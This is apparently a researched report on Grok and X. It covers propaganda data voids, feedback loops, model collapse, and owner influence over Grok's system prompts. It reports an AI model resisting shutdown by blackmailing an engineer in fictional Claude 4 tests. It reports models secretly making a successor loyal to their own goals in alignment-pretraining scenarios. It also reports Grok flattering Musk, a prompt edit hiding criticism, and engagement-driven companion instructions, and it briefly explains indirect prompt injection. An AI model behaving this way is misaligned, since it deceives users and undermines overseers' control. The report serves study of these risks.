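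The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports that Reporters Without Borders asked chatbots for material from sanctioned outlets in June and August 2026. Grok, ChatGPT and Claude supplied it, while Meta AI refused, which shows that chatbots can block such material. Meta also owns social networks, so combining a platform with an assistant doesn't make Grok's behaviour unavoidable. A chatbot can cite a source without endorsing it, and may need to when answering a question about Russian claims.

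### Flooding the web or filling a gap?

The Pravda network is a group of more than 190 websites that republish pro-Russian claims in many languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper about an open language model whose developers filtered out such sites, reports that the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to get them into AI training data rather than to attract human readers. Researchers call this tactic LLM grooming. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers.

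*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) offers a less alarming explanation. When a chatbot searches for a subject on which reliable sources have published little, known as a data void, it may cite a Pravda site simply because it finds nothing better.

In April 2025, researchers put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok-2, repeating them from two countries to collect 416 answers. Only 5 percent of the answers supported a false claim. Another measure, citations of the Pravda network, found them in 8 percent of answers, almost all from Copilot. These citations came almost entirely from prompts about obscure claims rather than well-known falsehoods that journalists had already debunked. If the network had thoroughly infiltrated the models, its sites should have appeared more widely.

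Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. Maristany de las Casas's results partly support their view, since only two links in that investigation led to the Pravda network.

But propagandists can create a data void deliberately. One who invents a story about a secret laboratory in a small town creates a subject that no reputable outlet has covered, then supplies the only articles about it. Alyukov and colleagues found evidence against broad infiltration, but they can't tell from it whether the network's owners were deliberately exploiting gaps, and they acknowledge that some voids may be artificial.

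Test results depend heavily on which subjects the researchers choose. In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested popular chatbots on falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia, which the chatbots mostly debunked. Two months later, the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reported results for questions chosen because they lacked mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70 percent of their answers. The study did not include Grok.

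Breaking news creates short-lived data voids on X. An attacker could exploit one during the first hour of the Harbour Street closure, but would lose much of the advantage once the council published an explanation.

### Instructions hidden in posts

A post can also contain text addressed to the assistant instead of its human readers. The assistant receives retrieved posts in the same input as its instructions, so it may follow part of a post as if it were a command. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Developers train models to treat retrieved text only as information, and they filter suspicious passages, but these defences are imperfect.

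If outsiders steer Grok through their posts on X, the likely result is a misleading public reply. The risk is more serious when an assistant can also send messages, open private files or spend money, because a stranger's post could then cause it to do those things.

### What Musk and SpaceX say about manipulation

SpaceX's prospectus describes Grok as "alleged to be susceptible" to data poisoning, wording that leaves open whether the allegation is true.

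In July 2025, Musk said that @grok had been "too compliant" with users' prompts and "too eager to please and be manipulated". That November, Grok told users that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, among other compliments, and he blamed "adversarial prompting". But some of the questions were simple comparisons, so a bias in the model or its instructions is at least as plausible an explanation.

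Both of Musk's explanations concern what people type to Grok, not what they plant in its training data. He may have made planting easier with his June 2025 request for "politically incorrect" facts, because attackers normally have to guess which text a developer will collect, and he had announced it in advance.

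## Do the assistant's own outputs come back as its inputs?

Some of Grok's outputs do come back as its inputs. Grok has searched the web and found a meme about its own earlier behaviour, and Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that Grok writes, cites conversations with Grok. xAI also trains new models partly on text from older ones. It is less clear how much of what Grok writes on X ends up in later training data, or how much Grok-based ranking changes what people post. A general collapse in quality looks unlikely as long as xAI keeps plenty of human-written text in the training data, but reusing Grok's outputs can preserve particular errors, including errors about Grok itself.

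### Grok looks up its own surname

In July 2025, days after @grok called itself "MechaHitler" on X, people asked the newly released Grok 4 for its surname. xAI said in a 15 July statement, quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, that Grok 4 has no surname, so it searched the internet and picked up the viral meme about the earlier posts.

The name reached the next version of Grok because people repeated it. @grok wrote the posts, users and journalists spread them, and within a week a search returned the joke as information about Grok. xAI had removed the worst posts from X, but not the copies. The question also fell into a data void, where a search finds no reliable pages, because Grok has no surname.

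xAI responded by editing the system prompt. According to The Decoder (2025), a new line told Grok to answer from its own analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". Musk's name was there because of another problem, Grok 4's habit of looking up his opinions. The edit was quick and cheap, but a surname is hardly a belief, and the meme is still on the web for a search to find.

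This is the best documented of the loops, because the company described both the fault and the repair. The same thing could happen with ordinary facts. Suppose @grok repeats the rumour about the crack in Harbour Street bridge at 8:20, and three people copy its reply. A search at 8:40 could then return @grok's own words as new evidence. xAI could easily exclude @grok's posts from the search results, but it would find it harder to recognise a post by someone who had paraphrased one.

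### Machine-written posts in the training data

xAI deliberately chooses some of Grok's output as training data, such as the fine-tuning examples that Grok 4.5 regenerated for Grok 4.6. The company has much less control over what Grok and other chatbots write on X.

@grok's replies make up less than 0.1 percent of posts on X. Mei and colleagues put the number at about 13,000 an hour in autumn 2025, or roughly 310,000 a day, while SpaceX counts 350 million daily posts in total. xAI has not said whether it removes these replies before training.

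Posts that people write with chatbots are a much larger source. *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn* (Spero, 2026) reports data from a browser extension made by Pangram, which sells AI-detection software. The extension checks posts as people scroll, and some users agreed to share their results. From April to June 2026, it classed 9 percent of X posts with 50 to 250 words and 29 percent of longer ones as fully AI-generated, according to a table reproduced by The Decoder. Close to half of the long articles on X were AI-generated or AI-assisted. The marketing news site PPC Land gives X's overall share as 10.0 percent.

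That 10 percent can't be applied to all 350 million daily posts. Pangram's categories start at 50 words, while the median post in the older sample of tweets had about 30 tokens, which is fewer than 30 words. The extension's users may also follow unusual accounts. As the technology news site 404 Media points out, the data cover what people come across while browsing, not the raw share of AI text. They are therefore more useful for judging what readers see than what a training set contains, since a training set can include posts that nobody read.

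AI probably wrote a larger share of the words than of the posts, because long posts are more often AI-written. For example, if Pangram's rates for short and long posts applied to 90 posts of 100 words and ten of 600 words, AI would have written 11 percent of the posts but 17 percent of the words.

Detectors make mistakes too. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used an open version of Pangram's detector on web pages and corrected for its error rates. For the period before chatbots became common, the uncorrected estimates of the share of AI text were substantially higher than the corrected ones. Pangram and its competitor GPTZero both sell detection, so they have a commercial interest in the problem looking large. *Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) reports that GPTZero flagged over 18 percent of 43 million posts scanned across several social media platforms since mid-July,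 and 42 percent of those on LinkedIn.

Older estimates were much lower. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites a study that classed around 2.5 percent of Reddit posts from January 2022 to July 2024 as AI-generated. Pangram's figure for Reddit in 2026 was 4.4 percent, but the methods differ, so the difference between the two numbers doesn't measure growth.

X may not be an unusually bad source in this respect. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* estimates, after correction, that about one in four crawlable web pages had AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. A developer that crawled the open web instead of X would still collect a lot of machine writing.

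### Grokipedia cites conversations with Grok

*What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) covers 883,858 Grokipedia articles, almost the entire encyclopedia, collected within three days of the site's launch in October 2025. The articles contained 1,050 citations of Grok conversations that X users had shared through public links. They also cited the @grok account 232 times, while the matching Wikipedia articles never cited it.

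Near its start, the encyclopedia's article on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister, states that the aftermath of a 1999 food contamination scandal affected trust in Belgian institutions during his time in office. The source is one of these conversations, in which a user asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on Verhofstadt. Grok's long answer included this claim and ended by calling the dirt "some solid, some speculative", a warning that the article omits.

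Triedman and Mantzarlis call this "LLM auto-citogenesis". Citogenesis is a joke term for how an unsourced claim on Wikipedia can become accepted as fact after a journalist repeats it and an editor cites the journalist. Here, a model can produce the source in response to a user's loaded question, and the same family of models then writes the article that cites it.

Such citations are rare. Triedman and Mantzarlis's percentages imply that Grokipedia had over 40 million citations in all, of which about three in every 100,000 were to Grok. But this count doesn't measure how much of the encyclopedia depends on Grok's judgement. More than half of the articles were labelled as adaptations of Wikipedia, and these stayed close to the original. Grok seems to have had more freedom in the rest, where its errors can appear without any citation to Grok.

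Grok's output becomes an assistant's input when that assistant relies on Grokipedia. Other companies' assistants have done so. The Guardian reported in January 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cited Grokipedia nine times in response to more than a dozen questions. There is less evidence about how often Grok cites the site. Grokipedia articles could also enter training data, since quality filters tend to favour long, tidy articles with many references. This reuse would be less visible than a citation. xAI has not disclosed whether it trains on Grokipedia.

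### The feed and users' ratings

Grok can also affect its future data without writing anything. In January 2026, X published the code that ranks its main feed. A model adapted from Grok-1 predicts how likely a user is to like a post, reply to it, repost it and so on. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results.

Suppose, with invented weights, that a like counts for 1 point and a reply for 10. The council's notice about Harbour Street has a 4 percent chance of a like and a 0.2 percent chance of a reply, so it scores 0.04 + 0.02, or 0.06. An angry post about collapsing bridges has a 2 percent chance of each, so it scores 0.02 + 0.2, or 0.22. More people see the angry post, more of them reply angrily, and writers who want an audience learn to write similar posts. A later model trained on X then has more of these posts in its training data.

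The ranking model shares an ancestor with the chatbot, but it is a different model. The code shows that it orders posts. Its effect on Grok's later training is an inference, and the size of that effect depends on whether xAI selects training posts by popularity.

Users' reactions reach the assistant more directly through ratings. In November 2025, xAI tested preliminary versions of Grok 4.1 on live users for two weeks before announcing it, and used their preferences to refine the model. In blind comparisons, users preferred the new model to the previous one about 65 percent of the time. This kind of test measures what real users want, which paid raters may misjudge.

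But people can prefer an answer because it agrees with them. If a developer keeps rewarding the preferred answers, the model may learn to flatter, and people who like being flattered may use it more and supply more of the ratings. Timoneda's finding that Grok 4.3 moved towards its users' opinions is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, since flattery can come from other parts of post-training.

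### How a model can forget

The best-known worry about feedback loops is model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes how models trained on earlier models' output reflect the original data less and less accurately. Unusual cases disappear first. Later, the output can become very uniform and bear little resemblance to what people wrote.

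A simple example using a normal distribution, or bell curve, shows how this happens. A model represents only how angry posts are, on a scale where human posts have a mean of 0 and a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 1. It estimates the mean and variance from *n* human posts and generates *n* new scores from the resulting curve. The next model is fitted only to those scores, and so on.

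The usual maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is slightly too small on average. It measures distances from the mean of the sample, which always lies at least as close to the sampled points, overall, as the true mean does. The expected variance therefore shrinks by the same factor in each generation:

expected variance after *k* generations = (1 − 1/*n*)ᵏ × original variance

With 100 scores per generation, the factor is 0.99, so about 37 percent of the variance (0.99¹⁰⁰) remains after 100 generations. With a million scores per generation, 99.99 percent would remain.

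Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* removes this bias, so the expected variance stays at 1. But Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance in any one chain of models still falls to zero. A simplified example shows why. Suppose each generation multiplies the variance by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal chances. The average factor is 1, but a chain with ten rises and ten falls ends with a variance of 1.5¹⁰ × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.06. A few chains with enormous variance keep the average at 1 while the variance in nearly all the others shrinks.

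Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how fast this happens, including for words. Their simplest language model knows only how often each word occurs. If a word appears *λ* times in a large original corpus, its chance of surviving *k* generations is approximately:

1 − exp(−*λg*ₖ), where *g*₁ = 1 and *g*ₖ₊₁ = 1 − exp(−*g*ₖ)

After ten generations, *g* is about 0.17. A word that appeared once in the original has a 16 percent chance of surviving that long. The chance is 82 percent for a word that appeared ten times, and a word that appeared 100 times is almost certain to survive. On X, the rare items might be a minority dialect or the only eyewitness account of an event.

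Suresh and colleagues conclude that forgetting common words takes a very long time, at least in models this simple. Large language models differ from these in many ways. For example, they can approximate a missing item from related ones, which a model that only counts words can't do.

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles. They had it write an artificial dataset of the same size and used that to fine-tune the next generation, and so on. Later generations wrote more of the text that the first model was most likely to produce, along with some that it would never have produced. They also got worse at predicting real articles. When each generation also trained on a random 10 percent of the original data, the decline was minor.

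### Why keeping the original data helps

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers don't throw away their old data each time they train a new model. They compared two chains of models. In one, each model trained only on the previous model's output. In the other, each model trained on the original data plus the output of all the earlier models.

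Their mathematical example uses linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Call the first model's error 1. If each batch replaces the last, every generation adds the same amount of new error, so the *n*th model has an error of *n*. If the data accumulate, the *i*th batch makes up only 1/*i* of the dataset when it arrives. Because the error is squared, that batch adds only 1/*i*²:

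error after *n* generations = 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²

This sum does not exceed π²/6 (about 1.64), no matter how many generations follow. The table compares the two chains with a third, in which the developer discards the human data but generates increasing amounts of synthetic data.

| Generation | Latest output only | Growing amount of synthetic data only | Original data plus all later output |
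|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | about 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | about 5.2 | 1.63 |

More synthetic text slows the growth in error, but the error stays bounded only in the chain that keeps the original data. Even there, an error of 1.64 is roughly that of a single model trained on 61 percent of the original data. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the result to a wider range of statistical models.

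Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in small language models with 9 to 125 million parameters, trained from scratch on children's stories. When new stories replaced old ones, the models got steadily worse, and one from the eighth generation wrote about "Grandma's possibilitant". When the stories accumulated, the models did at least as well as the first. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the experiment doesn't test the loss of human variety very well.

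Accumulating the data worked less well for pictures of faces, where it greatly slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses.

### What later work adds

Part of the dispute is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one image experiment, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues disagreed because it had stopped rising.

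Schaeffer and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the earlier paper, argue that the most catastrophic predictions assume developers discard all their human data, which is unrealistic. They still take the loss of rare cases seriously. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) reviews the theory and likewise reports that mixing clean and synthetic data reduces collapse for many kinds of model.

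The amount of human data needed is less settled. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes from a mathematical analysis that more is needed than earlier work implied, and that adding a small, fixed proportion of human text is not enough.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) raises a different problem. In its linear model, a consistently wrong rule generates the synthetic data. If *p* is the synthetic share of the data and *c*² measures how wrong the rule is, the error can't fall much below a floor proportional to *p*²*c*², however much data the developer adds. Halving the synthetic share cuts the floor to a quarter, but eliminating the floor requires removing nearly all of the bad data.

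This is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result. Their synthetic data contain new random errors in each generation, which partly cancel out, but a mistake that Grok makes consistently does not. If thousands of replies give the same wrong date for a battle, more replies only make the date look better supported.

### Which case X resembles

X is much closer to accumulation than to replacement. Its archive goes back to 2006, long before ChatGPT, and people add posts every day. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' models received no new human data after the first generation, so X is better off in that respect. xAI also has text from many other sources. None of this suggests that training on X will make Grok decline into gibberish.

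The comparison depends on what xAI does with the archive. A monthly update that used only recent posts would contain little of the older human text, although the model would start from weights already trained on it. Over many such updates, the model could gradually lose what the recent posts leave out.

Machines may write most of the text about a small subject even when there is plenty of human text overall. Suppose someone tags @grok under a post about a village council meeting, @grok replies, and two other users paste the reply elsewhere. A later model's training data may then contain more text about the meeting from Grok than from anyone who attended. No experiment on model collapse has the structure of X, where people ask for the machine's text, argue with it and choose which parts to repeat. Their choices can remove errors or spread the most entertaining ones.

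### Does a model become what people say about it?

Posts on X include jokes and complaints about Grok, and screenshots of its worst replies. The danger is that a model trained on these posts may learn from them how an AI assistant, or Grok in particular, is supposed to behave.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the general idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by pre-training four models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They trained the first on about 550 billion tokens of ordinary web text. For the second, they filtered out most discussion of AI, replacing about 9 percent of the data. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus about 1 percent of synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and stories, in which AIs faced high-stakes decisions. The AIs behaved badly in one model's synthetic documents and well in the other's.

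The researchers then told each model it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either follow its developers' goals or secretly make the successor loyal to the model's own goals. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first group of questions but not the second.

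| Pre-training text | Questions the documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Training on text about good AI had a large effect that carried over to new situations, while training on more text about bad AI had a small effect that didn't carry over. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the model trained on the bad examples was choosing more or less at random. But ordinary web text did make the models behave worse than text that rarely mentioned AI.

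All four models then received the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about good AI chose the bad action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the one trained on ordinary text. The model trained on extra documents about bad AI also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest the same explanation as for Li and colleagues' 4chan experiment, that bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model whose training data contained more of it.

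Adding the good documents only in the last 1 percent of training worked almost as well as adding them throughout. After post-training, the rate of bad choices was 15.2 percent with the late addition and 13.2 percent with documents added throughout. When the researchers added documents about bad AI late, some of the harm did last through post-training, which is a reason to be careful with any late update made from recent posts.

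The tests were simple multiple-choice questions, and a model might not act on the answers it picks. The researchers could do only one training run for each kind of data. The models were also far weaker than a current Grok, and their post-training was much lighter than a large company's.

In related work, Anthropic reported that Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded this behaviour. They concluded that post-training had mostly failed to cover such situations, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pre-training about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. Claude behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI another name, which fits the idea that it was no longer acting as its trained character.

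The team then trained models on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of the character it wants Claude to have. In the best version, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. Stories helped even when they were not about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues think science fiction was the most likely source of the bad expectations, but the experiment doesn't establish that, because good stories can also correct a habit that came from somewhere else.

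The amount of talk on X is probably not the main concern for Grok. Users tagged @grok in about a million posts a day in the last week of August 2025, or 0.3 percent of SpaceX's daily total. If X supplied a tenth of a training corpus, posts like these would make up about 0.03 percent of it, far below the 1 percent that Tice and colleagues added. In most of these posts, users ask about something other than Grok's character.

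Such posts could have an influence out of proportion to their number because they use Grok's name. Tice and colleagues' documents were about AIs in general, whereas a post that reads "Grok is MechaHitler" describes how Grok in particular behaves. A model might learn this only as a fact about a scandal in 2025, just as it can know about a villain without imitating him, or it might treat the post as a description of the character it is supposed to play. The July 2025 edit to the system prompt instructs Grok to disregard what past versions believed, but it can't remove an expectation that a later model has already absorbed in training. To find out whether posts can create such an expectation, researchers would have to train matching models with and without the posts about Grok, then compare how they behave when told that their name is Grok.

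## What does it add that one owner controls both the platform and the model?

Common ownership lets one person influence what people post on X, which posts they see and how Grok answers their questions, without another company's consent. Most of the documented cases from 2025 concern Grok's answers. Instructions written inside xAI changed what Grok told people about Musk and politics, sometimes within days of a public complaint from Musk. A developer with no social network could have written the same instructions. Owning X adds a large audience for Grok's answers, control over who else can use X's posts, and fewer independent ways to catch an error.

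### What the owner controls

| Under the owner's control | What a change can do | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation rules | Alter which posts stay up for Grok to retrieve or train on | The written rules and some of the enforcement |
| Feed ranking | Make some posts popular and encourage more like them | The code X published in January 2026 |
| Access to data | Keep posts from rival developers and from researchers | X's terms and any deals it announces |
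| Training | Change the model everywhere it runs | Broad categories of data |
| System prompt | Change answers the same day | The text xAI publishes |
| The @grok account | Put answers into public threads | The replies, until someone deletes them |

Any AI developer controls the training and system prompt of its own assistant. The rest of the owner's control comes from owning X. A rival can open an account on X that answers questions, as Perplexity has done, but it has to follow X's rules.

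Suppose the crack in Harbour Street bridge is real this time, and the platform's owner also owns the firm that maintains the bridge. The owner could have the platform show fewer unconfirmed reports about infrastructure and restrict photographs of closed sites for safety reasons. The owner could also have the assistant's system prompt changed so that it relies on official statements from maintenance firms. Each change sounds reasonable, but together they would leave a driver with hardly any way to learn about the crack.

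Separate checks are valuable because they rarely all fail at once. Someone who doubts a post on X can read other people's posts, look for a Community Note or ask @grok. As an invented example, suppose each of these fails to correct a false post one time in five, independently of the others. All three would then fail 0.8 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If a single decision could make them all fail together, the figure could be as high as 20 percent. The real checks already overlap because @grok reads posts and notes. No public evidence shows X and xAI coordinating their rules, ranking and instructions in this way on any subject.

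### The February and May instructions

In February 2025, a week after xAI released Grok 3, X users found a line in its system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, confirmed the change and said the company had reversed it as soon as people pointed it out. He said a former OpenAI employee had made the edit without asking anyone, and wrote that "Elon was not involved at any point" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). When Fortune asked, Grok answered that Musk "amplifies disinformation".

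No public evidence contradicts Babuschkin's account. But if it is right, an employee thought hiding criticism of the owner would help, and could make the change for every user without anyone else's approval. Staff can act on a guess about what the owner would like, even if he gives no order.

xAI had changed Grok's answers about Musk for a better reason days earlier, after the bot told users that both he and Trump deserved the death penalty. A refusal to choose people for execution can protect everyone equally. The line about misinformation protected two named men, and it did so by removing evidence, so a user who didn't know about it would just have seen an answer with fewer critical sources.

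These events came a month before xAI acquired X, so the merger itself can't explain them.

The next case was much easier to notice, because for a few hours on 14 May 2025 @grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa under unrelated posts. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that it did this in response to questions about HBO's name changes, a baseball player's salary and a wrestling match. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes a baseball podcast asking for a player's statistics, which @grok supplied before starting a monologue about attacks on white farmers. CNBC reproduced the behaviour.

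xAI said someone had modified @grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, to make it give "a specific response on a political topic". The person had got around the company's review process. xAI did not name the person or say what had happened to them. It promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to stop employees changing them without review, and to have a team monitor @grok's answers around the clock.

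Musk, who was born in South Africa, had often posted about the supposed persecution of white people there. That makes the choice of subject suspicious but doesn't show that he ordered the edit. The promised checks did not prevent @grok's antisemitic posts that July.

The May edit was easy to notice because it caused strange replies to questions on unrelated subjects, such as baseball. An instruction that affected only questions about South Africa might have lasted much longer.

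### Grok 4 looks up Musk's opinions

Two months later, Grok 4 began consulting Musk's opinions even though its system prompt didn't instruct it to. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes asking it to say in one word whom it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The visible summary of its reasoning included a web search for Musk's stance and then a search of his X posts for "Israel", "Palestine", "Gaza" or "Hamas". The searches returned 10 web pages and 19 posts. According to the summary, Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence". Grok answered "Israel".

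The behaviour varied. When another user asked the same question, Grok searched instead for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok ignored the one-word limit, ran five searches and wrote a long comparison of the arguments. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports similar searches on abortion and US immigration, but none for a question about the best type of mango.

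Grok 4's instructions told it to look for sources representing all sides of a controversial question. Willison guessed that the model had connected its identity as an xAI product with xAI's owner, Elon Musk, and so treated a question about its own opinion as a question about Musk's. xAI later gave a similar explanation. On 13 July it added a note to the prompt acknowledging that this was not the right policy for a "truth-seeking AI" and that a fix to the model itself was "in the works". Two days later it added the instruction to answer independently of Musk, xAI and past versions of Grok.

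Reviewing the prompt would not have revealed this problem in advance, because the behaviour came from the model's reasoning. Owning a platform wasn't strictly necessary for the behaviour, but it made it easier. Another company's assistant could search for its chief executive's interviews, but Grok has a built-in tool for searching X, where Musk frequently posts about the subjects people ask Grok about.

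### Praise for Musk in November

Grok 4.1 came out on 17 November 2025. Within days, @grok was posting that Musk was smarter than Albert Einstein, would beat Mike Tyson in a fight, and was a better pick than Peyton Manning in the 1998 NFL draft. It also called him the greatest person in modern history, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*.

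xAI deleted many of the replies. By Friday 21 November, @grok had stopped answering questions that compared Musk with other people, reported Henry Moore of the British radio station LBC. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", and xAI answered Engadget's questions with "Legacy Media Lies".

The Verge's *Grok's Elon Musk worship is getting weird* (2025) reports that the praise appeared in @grok's public replies but not in the private chatbot. The published instructions already told Grok not to rely on Musk's beliefs. The cause was therefore probably something specific to Grok on X, such as an unpublished instruction, a different version of the model or the posts it retrieved. A general tendency to flatter users wouldn't explain the praise well, because Musk was usually not the person asking. xAI has not given a fuller explanation, so this is the least understood of the four cases.

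### What the New York Times measured

Embarrassing replies can't show whether Grok's politics changed overall. In September 2025, the New York Times published an analysis of thousands of its answers. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters used 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago. They in effect recreated past versions of the public bot by putting the questions to Grok through the developer service, each time adding a system prompt xAI had used earlier.

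Musk's public complaints about Grok had given researchers some obvious dates to examine. In June 2025, Grok told an X user that right-wing political violence in America "tends to be more deadly", a claim that several studies support. Fast Company's *Inside Elon Musk's Grok* (2025) quotes Musk's response: "Major fail, as this is objectively false." He accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and said he was working on it.

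| Version of the instructions | What changed | Example from the answers |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May | Earlier prompt | Declined to say whether the left or right had been more violent since 2016 |
| 6 July | Told to be "politically incorrect" | Associated the left with more violent incidents |
| 8 July | "Politically incorrect" line removed after the antisemitic posts | Said there are "potentially infinite" genders |
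| 11 July | Told not to "blindly trust" mainstream media | Called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there are two |

By 11 July, Grok's answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that the first update after the antisemitic posts pushed the answers sharply left for a few days, and that the gap between subjects widened over the period. On 15 July, xAI restored a prompt that allowed "politically incorrect" answers.

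Another change came even sooner after a complaint. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered misinformation and disinformation. WBUR (2025) reported that Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and that the answer then became low fertility rates. Musk has warned about falling birth rates for years.

The Times's design is strong because its reporters asked Grok the same questions under different instructions. If the underlying model stayed the same, changes in the answers must come from the instructions or from random variation, and collecting thousands of answers reduces the effect of random variation. The reporters also tested a version without xAI's editorial instructions, which The Decoder calls "Unprompted Grok". Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. So the rightward shift in mid-2025 came largely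 from a few lines of instructions, and training on X posts would not explain it well.

A recreated bot isn't identical to the one people used, however. @grok answers under other people's posts, and the test depends on having its complete instructions. Forty-one questions also can't cover all of politics. The finding may no longer hold for the model itself. In October 2026, Convovo's test used the same kind of developer service, where xAI's public prompts don't normally apply, and found a heavy preference for Republicans.

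The analysis can't establish who ordered each edit, but Musk twice promised in public to change an answer he disliked, and the answer then changed in his direction, which is good evidence of an owner's influence. The leftward movement on other questions suggests that his control was imprecise, since a phrase like "politically incorrect" doesn't specify how a model should answer questions about abortion.

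At least one outside expert had already suspected that xAI's instructions were influencing Grok's answers. In early July, Grok told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", citing the conservative Heritage Foundation. The programmer Lucas Hansen told Fortune (2025) that the apparent shift followed xAI's new instruction about media bias.

### Published prompts and the aim of neutrality

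xAI's stated aims are political neutrality and an AI that is "maximally truth-seeking". Some evidence supports its claim to independence. Axios' *Musk's "based" Grok 3 takes the middle of the road* (2025) reports that in early tests Grok 3 answered controversial questions much as its rivals did, though it was sometimes more willing to consider both sides. Grok has also told users that Musk "spreads lies", and Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that its views often contradicted his.

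xAI is also more open about its prompts than most large developers. The public repository described on GitHub by xAI holds the prompts for both the chat assistant and the @grok account. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited xAI with regularly publishing the full text, and found no such disclosure for the leading systems of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. Anthropic published its chat prompts, but not its descriptions of the tools available to the model.

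X users found the February instruction because they could see Grok's prompt, and the Times could recreate old versions because xAI had published them. A company that keeps its prompts secret could make similar edits that would be harder for outsiders to detect, so the number of known incidents is a poor way to compare developers.

But the prompts xAI publishes aren't a complete record of what Grok runs on. Willison found that one of the lines xAI blamed for the July 2025 episode had never appeared in them. He also couldn't tell what instructions Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version, was using. Prompts also don't show what behavior xAI rewarded in training, and those rewards may be why Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions without being told to.

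### How usage targets can shape an assistant

A company that earns money from attention has a reason to make its assistant hard to stop using. X was already measuring attention in seconds when its assistant was still limited. Robison (2024) reported in Fortune that Musk posted a graph in January 2024 showing that people spent an average of 360.7 billion "user seconds" on the platform.

Musk later promoted a similar measure for Grok called "user active seconds", which tracks how long people spend talking to the chatbot. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, an early 2026 Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reports that he championed it repeatedly in meetings, citing two people familiar with them. Neither Musk nor xAI answered the Post's detailed questions.

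The aim discussed in meetings also appears in source code that the Post obtained and verified. The instructions for Ani, a flirtatious animated companion in the Grok app, told it to be extremely jealous and to expect the user's "undivided adoration". Another companion's instructions read "if the convo stalls, toss in a fun question or a random story".

@grok was also meant to engage people. One of the old instructions behind the July 2025 episode told it to "keep it engaging". In a statement that Willison reproduced, xAI concluded that these instructions had in some cases led @grok to ignore its core values "in order to make the response engaging to the user".

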